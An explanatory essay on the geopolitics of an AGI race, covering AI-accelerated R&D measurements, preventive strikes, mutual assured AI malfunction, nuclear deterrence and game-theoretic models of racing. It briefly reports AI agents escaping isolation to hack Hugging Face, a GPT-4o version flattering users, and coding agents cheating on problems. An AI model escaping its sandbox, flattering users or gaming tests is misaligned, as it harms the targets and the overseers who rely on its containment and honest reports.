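AI could also help a country turn research into weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, and argues that this could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. A state one year behind would face weapons about ten years ahead of its own. Progress would be uneven, because AI can speed up mathematics and software more easily than slow physical experiments.

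Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. AI systems have already broken into real companies. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But an army's command network should be much harder to attack than a technology company's network.

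The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) expects the advantage to be smaller. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even if greater intelligence helps a state find the best gamble, the state is still gambling. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about the main attack. If the Allies had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. Cyberattacks also have limits. States can keep critical systems disconnected from the internet, and Russia has not disabled Ukrainian society with cyberattacks, despite having strong reasons to use all its cyber weapons.

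Speed helps an army, but its opponents can adapt. As drones became more important in Ukraine, both sides invested in jamming systems and simple nets. An army using AGI would lose equipment quickly, so its factories' ability to replace it would limit how much the army could achieve. Winning battles might still not be enough. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger also expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting the core interests of the states that have them.

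Weisiger's case is strongest for the period just after one country develops AGI, when both sides still have similar factories. It is weaker if that country's economy has already begun to outgrow its rival's, because it could then replace its losses much faster. Weisiger also thinks military AI will be destabilising only if leaders overestimate how quickly it will help them. This is not very reassuring, because in the commitment-problem account a state may attack because of what it expects, even if it is wrong.

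### What has been measured so far?

The best public evidence that AI research is speeding up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

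METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

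Outsiders can't fully check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details could give others "a road map" for going faster. The redactions are a small example of a leading company trying to prevent copying.

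AI has improved less at work that requires judgement. In a follow-up study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If choosing what to study remains a human job, it could become the bottleneck as AI speeds up everything else.

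Google DeepMind's evidence is weaker. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant overall speed-up in the lab's AI research. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human work. An internal index of Gemini's abilities had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30 per cent increase was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with a modest acceleration or none.

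At the end of November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The pace may have changed after October, but his remark is not strong evidence that it did, because Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had already made a similar claim in the same week that the lab reported no significant speed-up.

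Some evidence suggests that others can catch up with the leading models within months. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by four months. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. With lags this short, a lasting monopoly looks difficult today. But companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is probably longer. If growth accelerates, even a constant lag of a few months could matter much more.

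Forecasters disagree about where these trends lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply. However, Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

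Doubling the pace at one company is much less than doubling a country's power. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains from AI are not yet high enough for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They extrapolate their tenfold speed-up from the work of human researchers, and Davidson's 70 per cent share of world output comes from an analogy with industrial Britain. Better estimates of r would require data that so far only AI companies have, on how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

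## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI programme or to protect its own lead?

A government that expects to fall far behind in AI has a reason to attack while it still can. But it would have to believe that the attack would work and wouldn't start a war worse than losing the race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects competing views on how often a government would hold all three beliefs.

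Karl Mueller of RAND, one contributor to the collection, counts cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations and threats as forms of preventive attack, along with missile strikes. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power lines, the AI models themselves, or the people who build and pay for them. Some of these attacks would be easier to attempt than a war because they would be cheap and hard to trace.

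### When an attack would look worthwhile

Burdette and Demelash base their low estimate of the risk of war on four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*. These are what kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. "Conflict" here includes extreme demands that the rival might make once it is stronger.

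Some invented numbers show how the four fit together. Suppose state B thinks that domination by state A would do it 100 units of harm. It sees a 50 per cent chance that A will soon gain a decisive lead, an 80 per cent chance that A would abuse that lead, and a 50 per cent chance that an attack would prevent this. B then expects an attack to prevent 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 20 units of harm. If B expects the attack itself to bring it 25 units of harm, it does not attack. If B becomes 90 per cent sure that A's lead is coming, the expected harm prevented rises to 36 units and B attacks.

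A could make B hold back again by spreading its computers over more sites. If that cut the attack's chance of success to 25 per cent, its value would fall to 18. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres for this reason.

Between nuclear powers, the potential losses from an attack would usually be the deciding factor in whether to attack. If an attack carried a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war in which B would lose 1,000, B's expected loss from that risk alone would be 100, as much as it could lose by doing nothing.

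Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios for preventive action and found war relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. The state without AGI has more to fear, but it has to guess whether AGI will do what its enthusiasts promise. A state that already has AGI has seen what it can do. It would probably also have better cyber tools and weapons, so it could expect to lose less in an attack and be more likely to succeed. If its rival is catching up, it also has the usual motive for preventive war, which is to fight before its lead shrinks.

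*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that the third phase is more dangerous than the second, though public argument so far has mostly been about the second. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, said that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first, the United States should consider extreme actions, including strikes on Chinese data centres. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, records wide criticism of the idea as reckless.

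CNAS formally recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, which falls far short of planning an attack. It also stresses that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence. That weakens the case for a strike, because if this process were slow, rivals would have time to respond in other ways.

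A state that is behind may also have better options than attacking. Mueller points out that China could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. If it did this, it would want American data centres to keep running.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed using the danger of attack to keep the peace. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

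Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sets out their reasoning. A rival that builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will either lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, which would leave everyone else at its mercy. Other states will therefore disable the project before it succeeds, and because each government can foresee this, none will dare to try for sole control of the technology.

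For this plan to work, each side needs a way to damage the other's AI programme. The proposed methods range from covertly sabotaging a training run to physically destroying AI infrastructure. Each side also needs to know what the other is building. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the plan's supporters therefore call for closer surveillance of rival AI programmes and stronger cyberattack capabilities. Finally, both sides need to know where the red line is. The supporters place it at any "destabilizing" project, especially one aimed at superintelligence.

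Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied to the proposal within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In Mazarr's later restatement, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that neither country would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold separates a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

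The threat of attack could also speed up the race it is meant to slow. If superintelligence would let A block any attack, A's best response is to build it before B acts. B knows this, so it has to act on early and uncertain signs. On this view, a minor or misread sign could then be enough to start a conflict.

Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because neither side could gain by striking first while the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, peace depends on each side being able to carry out a successful first strike. This is probably the most damaging objection, because better intelligence and clearer red lines would not remove it.

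Supporters have better answers on whether each side can see what the other is doing. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that China will track American AI closely and that American projects probably won't be secure enough to prevent it. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, cites a RAND finding that leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. But B also has to draw the right conclusion from what it sees. IAPS notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model can become superintelligent, so Beijing might watch the right project and see no reason to stop it.

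A supporter of the plan could also argue that a saboteur need not hit hundreds of targets, since corrupting one important training run might set the leader back by months. But Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyberattacks have mostly fallen short of what strategists hoped for, chiefly because they need scarce experts. He expects AI to relieve that shortage. The country with the best AI would benefit most, so A would gain tireless AI hackers and defenders just when B most needed its threat to work.

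Sabotage would only delay a programme, and it might also drive the programme into secrecy. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons through a larger and more secret programme. A would likewise have strong reasons to hide what it rebuilt.

A could try to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate, but Mueller doubts that a threat to respond in kind would be enough. A state losing the race would gladly give up its own weaker AI programme to cripple the leader's. A would have to threaten something worse, but B may not believe the threat if the sabotage is small, or may ignore it if B expects to stay anonymous.

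Protection has problems too. A has to spend money and accept slower progress before any attack happens, and B can look for whatever A has left unprotected. If B has almost nothing to lose by attacking, it may try even with a tiny chance of success. Still, a hardened data centre threatens nobody, unlike a new missile, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes resilience central to a broader strategy. Protection conflicts directly with MAIM, though, because MAIM works only if both sides' AI programmes remain easy to damage.

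### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A large lead in AI would be much less frightening if the weaker state could still destroy the leader's cities. Fearon argues in the 2025 collection that it could. Before 1945, a much richer country could build a bigger army and overrun a poorer one. But North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 per cent of America's, is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. If this is right, even a country that had outgrown the rest of the world could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

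The leader could escape this position by destroying all the rival's weapons in a first strike. It would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, and hit them at nearly the same time. If there are 200 such targets and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it has about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent per target, there is still about an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. Fearon himself objects that the attacker could not know its odds, because it could never test such an operation under real conditions.

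The defender can make its weapons harder to find by putting out decoys. Fearon also cites work by Edward Geist arguing that combining the data from so many sensors may be more than any computer can manage. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. Hackers might disable the defender's command systems for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems were restored. The defender could also disconnect those systems from outside networks and rely partly on printed codes.

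The other way to escape nuclear deterrence would be a near-perfect missile defence, which Fearon thinks is even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably or travel among decoys, and a bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control the minds of generals or leaders, but in that case nuclear weapons might not be among the most serious problems.

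*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an essay on the technical side of the question, is less reassuring. Satellites that track launchers, interceptors in space and more accurate missiles all use known technology. They are too expensive or too slow to deploy on the necessary scale today, but AI could greatly lower their cost by automating most of the research and engineering. A first strike would also leave fewer warheads for a missile shield to stop. If the strike destroyed 95 per cent of 400 warheads and the shield stopped 90 per cent of the remaining 20, two would get through on average. Two warheads could still kill millions of people, and the essay does not address whether any leader would accept that.

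The disagreement is largely about who would adapt first. Fearon expects the defender to see new threats coming and respond. But navies plan submarines decades ahead. OpenAI gives the example of AI that speeds up undersea sensing research tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at today's pace. A state's submarines might then be easier to find for a few years before their replacements were ready.

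Fearon makes what seems a strong case that a leader could not strike first with confidence. His argument gives less reason to rule out a crisis during such a gap, and he accepts that mutual fear in a crisis is a more likely danger than a planned surprise attack. A state that thought its deterrent was weakening might also let machines make launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think the idea could appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

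### What leaders believe, and what they don't know

None of this would keep the peace if leaders believed otherwise. Mueller argues that beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its real effects or how quickly it arrives. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI can do in war, but admits that a government has little influence on these beliefs compared with companies trying to attract investors.

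Burdette and Demelash similarly find the risk highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but not telling them also seems foolish.

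Leaders don't appear to hold such beliefs yet. According to Mazarr, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment looks like a last chance to act. That expectation fits a slow spread of AI through the economy better than an intelligence explosion.

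Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the danger is greatest before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important may be coming but can't tell how far along their rivals are, what they intend or what would provoke them. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. She concludes that faster progress could be safer, provided that governments can see roughly how it is going. Once AGI exists, it might even help leaders see how an opponent is likely to interpret a threat or a blockade.

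The argument depends heavily on this proviso. Kreps assumes that governments and rival companies can observe signs such as test results and the scale of training, and she accepts that a state could gain by hiding them while others are open. A fast race could easily be secretive. Brundage, in the same collection, considers the speed itself dangerous because it leaves less time for safety and for managing crises. According to the bargaining theory of war, a faster shift in power is also harder to offset with concessions.

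RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that doubt about AGI might add to the pressure for a preventive attack but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks. The effect probably depends on what leaders are unsure about. In the numerical example, B held back because it doubted that A's lead would be decisive. If B were certain the lead would be decisive and unsure only whether A was two months or two years away, that uncertainty would push it to act early. Kreps's ambiguous period would therefore become more dangerous as governments came to believe in AGI, even if they learned nothing new about each other.

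### Two precedents

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 shows the risk of relying on a rival's caution. The United States had supplied most of Japan's oil until that summer, when it cut off the supply after Japan expanded its war in Asia. Japanese leaders knew American industry was far larger than theirs and doubted they could win a long war. But their fuel was running down and the American navy was growing, so they attacked while they had a chance. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI could plausibly feel the same desperation.

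The comparison has limits. Japan was already fighting to conquer China, and it could get its oil back only by giving up that war. No country could retaliate against its attack with nuclear weapons. A shortage of advanced chips would slow China's AI companies but, unlike an oil shortage, would not stop China's ships and aircraft from moving.

In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. The United States was far stronger, regarded China as hostile, and could see the threat coming. President Kennedy's government sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month.

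So a powerful state can choose to let a hostile rival acquire a revolutionary weapon. But a few Chinese bombs did not threaten to make the American arsenal useless, and some officials had concluded they would not change the balance of power much. A government that expected AGI to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage would see more at stake. Both cases also involved visible things, oil tanks and a test site, whereas much of an AI programme is software.

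### Taiwan

The United States and China, the two rivals in the AI race, might fight over Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. The chipmaker TSMC produces most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, and American AI companies depend on them. China could therefore hurt the American AI industry by blockading or invading the island, without striking American soil. China would also lose access to Taiwanese chips, but it would lose less because US export controls already deny it many of the best ones.

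A state might attack a rival's AI sector during a war that AI didn't cause. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might do this to force concessions or weaken the other's economy and army. A war over the island's political status could then lead to the attacks on data centres that MAIM's supporters had hoped to deter.

Better military AI could also change how each side rates its chances of winning. Fearon suggests that AI which found targets faster could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific, already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, at the start of an invasion. He guesses that once several states have AGI, it will favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to cross open ground, or in this case water, where sensors can find them. The danger is greatest if China gets such systems first and expects the advantage to be brief.

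However, an attack on Taiwan would be a slow way to stop an American lead in AI. American data centres would keep the chips they already have, and TSMC has begun to make advanced chips in Arizona. Losing the Taiwanese factories would slow the growth of American computing power over the following years, but it would do little to stop an intelligence explosion driven mainly by better software, which is when China would have most reason to attack.

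## Why do rivals race, and what does racing do to alignment?

A government that fears a rival's AI programme but doesn't want to attack it can try to build AGI first. Companies face a similar choice on a smaller scale when they decide how long to test a model before releasing it. Each side may give up precautions it would rather keep, because it expects the other to give them up too.

### When racing pays

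*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each make one choice without knowing the other's. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or race, which means going faster and giving less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the cautious country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either races, both lose c, which covers the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

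Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. Two cautious countries each expect 6 (half of 10 plus half of 2). A country that races alone expects 7.6 − c, and its cautious rival expects 4.4 − c. If both race, each expects 6 − c.

| Shared cost (c) | Both cautious | Racing alone | Cautious against a racer | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3 |

When c is 1, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5, although both would get 6 if they were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, a country that races against a cautious rival lowers its own payoff from 6 to 4.6, so neither has a reason to abandon mutual caution. This is a coordination game, much like the Stag Hunt. The change happens where c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), the racer's extra chance of winning multiplied by the extra value of coming first, which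 is 1.6 here.

A high c doesn't rule out a race, however. If its rival races, a country incurs c whatever it does, and caution would only lower its chance of winning. Mutual racing is therefore stable at every value of c, and each country has to judge how likely the other is to hold back. With these numbers, caution is worthwhile only if that probability is at least 1.6/c, which is 53 per cent when c is 3 and 16 per cent when c is 10. When c is 1, caution is worse even if the rival is certain to hold back.

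*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that players will race however large the shared catastrophe would be. It argues that governments will rationally dismantle safety measures if they see coming second as an infinite loss. In the RAND model, this would make the gap between A and B infinite, so no finite c could make mutual caution stable. Few leaders would describe the loss as infinite, but they might come close to treating it that way. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning from proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

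### When the choice repeats

Governments can change course as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round. AGI arrives in any round with a fixed probability, and until then both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress. In many repeated games, players cooperate because they can punish cheating later. In this model, the game ends when AGI arrives, so nobody can punish a country that cheats in the final round.

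Cooperation can still work if the game is repeated. Suppose both countries stay cautious until one of them races, and then both race for good. We can leave out the smaller returns and set c at 1, which made racing unavoidable in the single game. A country that breaks the deal gains 1.6 only if AGI arrives in that round, but it makes the cost of 1 certain, because both countries will be racing when AGI arrives. Keeping the deal is better as long as the chance of AGI arriving in one round is below 62.5 per cent.

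A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and respond. If this takes a year and AGI might be months away, the deal no longer holds. An intelligence explosion could therefore make a race much harder to stop. The threat of permanent racing is also weakened by the harm it would do to the country that carried it out. After one violation, both sides would do better to return to caution, so a government might expect its rival to forgive a violation.

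The smaller returns that countries earn before AGI arrives can help them keep a deal to be cautious. If AGI is far off and both countries earn more each round when both are cautious than when both race, those earnings eventually outweigh everything else. But the deal is harder to keep if one country can earn a lot in the meantime by racing while its rival holds back.

### What changes if the rivals differ?

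Both countries in the RAND model hold the same beliefs about the benefits and risks. Suppose instead that one government puts c at 3 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried government will race. If the more worried government knows this, it does better by racing too, since it expects a payoff of 3 from racing and 1.4 from caution. Persuading only one government that AGI is dangerous would therefore not prevent a race.

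The cost in the model also stays the same whether one country races or both do. If a second racer added more than 1.6 to the cost, a country would do better to stay cautious even against a racing rival. This could happen if two reckless projects were much harder to contain than one, or if mutual racing greatly raised the risk of war. The assumption of a fixed cost is more realistic if one reckless project is enough to cause the catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption and the shared beliefs among the limits of their model.

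Real rivals are also rarely equal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states with different chances of reaching superintelligence, each of which can pause or race. It puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. Both states pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. If they think it would be less bad, near-equals race. But when one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races, because cutting corners is the weaker state's only chance to overtake. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, since neither state can be confident that racing would succeed.

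An experiment supports the idea that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. This is weak evidence about states, because governments have far more to lose than people playing a game, but it suggests that the tendency doesn't depend on the perfect rationality that the models assume.

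*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends the analysis to sabotage. In Root's basic game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, and each addition makes competition fiercer. Repetition can encourage restraint in the model of Abraham and colleagues, so whether it does depends on what else the rivals can do to each other. Root's countries have reason to cooperate only once the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time. This fits the RAND result that mutual caution becomes stable when the shared loss is large enough.

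### How much safety would a developer give up?

An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), treats safety as a matter of degree. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

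If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where µ is the range of skill, e is the hostility between teams and n is the number of teams. Safety falls when there are more teams or more hostility. It rises with µ because a team gains little by reducing safety when skill varies widely. If every team knows every other team's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

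The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if no team knows any skill level | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team has more reason to skimp on precautions when it knows it is weak, or when it is strong but sees a rival close behind, than when it can't tell how it compares with its rivals. The percentages mean little outside the model, which assumes that full precautions remove all risk.

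This result seems to conflict with the usual advice that rivals should be open with each other. But the teams in this model learn who is ahead and have no way to make a deal, while the countries in the repeated RAND game need to know whether the other side is racing in order to punish it for doing so. The same document may reveal both kinds of information. A detailed safety report can reassure a rival that a company is testing its models properly while also showing how far along the company is.

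*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to three AI companies. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Each company gains by arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main example, the companies race through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent.

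Those figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the strength of competition until the model's companies choose to race at the assumed speed. The more useful result is that if a single company slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only partway to that pace, so the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule.

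### Would winning be worth it?

The models so far assume that coming first is worth a lot. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing defeats itself. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that the technology would bring a decisive military advantage and that other governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what would follow.

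A rival that expected to end up at America's mercy would have a strong motive to attack before the American AI project succeeded. The United States might prevent an attack by hiding the project, but a project that large would be very hard to hide. It could also let China believe it still had a good chance of winning, but then the race would have to be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. The United States gains little by racing if China can steal the results, but China has more reason to attack if it can't steal them.

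The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The system would probably have to improve extremely fast to gain such an advantage before rivals could catch up or intervene, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If its makers did keep control, those few people would hold overwhelming power at home, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

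Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint to any kind of race. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

They also describe how a race could start anyway. Suppose the American government sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds one.

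The argument is less persuasive to leaders who don't share all the fears behind it. A president who trusts a company's control methods may put the risk far below 10 per cent, even while expecting a decisive advantage. A leader who expects to be in charge of the system may not see more power at home as a drawback. So Katzke and Futerman give good reasons for countries to want mutual restraint, but weaker reasons to think it will happen.

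In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that advocates may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The single-choice RAND game leaves out this reaction because neither country sees the other's choice before making its own. In reality, the US and Chinese governments watch each other closely, and China would find it hard to ignore a crash programme announced by the US.

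### From rivalry to weaker alignment

The most direct evidence of corner-cutting is that models get less time for testing before release. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage notes that by 2025 the leading companies described outside tests of their models lasting a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Practice may have made testing quicker, but Brundage argues that if that were the whole explanation, companies would also be fixing more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and users reported that widely available coding agents cheated on programming problems.

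Brundage also points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said the company might relax its safeguards if others did. A company that expected to face a prisoner's dilemma might well write such a clause, but having the clause doesn't show that any of the three has used it.

Companies can also slow down on their own, which they would not do in a strict prisoner's dilemma. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

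The effect may be small, however. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay, and its competitors haven't promised to wait. Growth in computing power can also offset part of a slowdown. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of computing power it uses for capability research finishes in 22 months instead of 18. Still, six weeks could be valuable for alignment if Anthropic uses them to fix specific problems.

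Competition could also draw money and computing power away from safety research. This is difficult to check, because the 5 per cent of computing power that companies devote to safety in Gan's model is an assumption, not a figure from company accounts. In the model, making every company raise its share to 25 per cent would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, a much smaller reduction than the common limit on capability research achieves. Safety research accumulates over time, and a larger budget can only partly make up for having less time. If that is roughly right, a company could increase its safety budget every year and still fall behind on alignment.

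Rivals also have reasons to hide their work. Rendall and colleagues argue that secrecy would hinder public debate about the risks, and that a race would make the United States and China less able to cooperate on safety research. Gan finds that if every company published its capability research at once, nobody could get ahead, and companies would slow to the pace that was best for all of them. In practice, companies delay publication and keep some findings to themselves. Publishing everything would also give those findings to foreign rivals.

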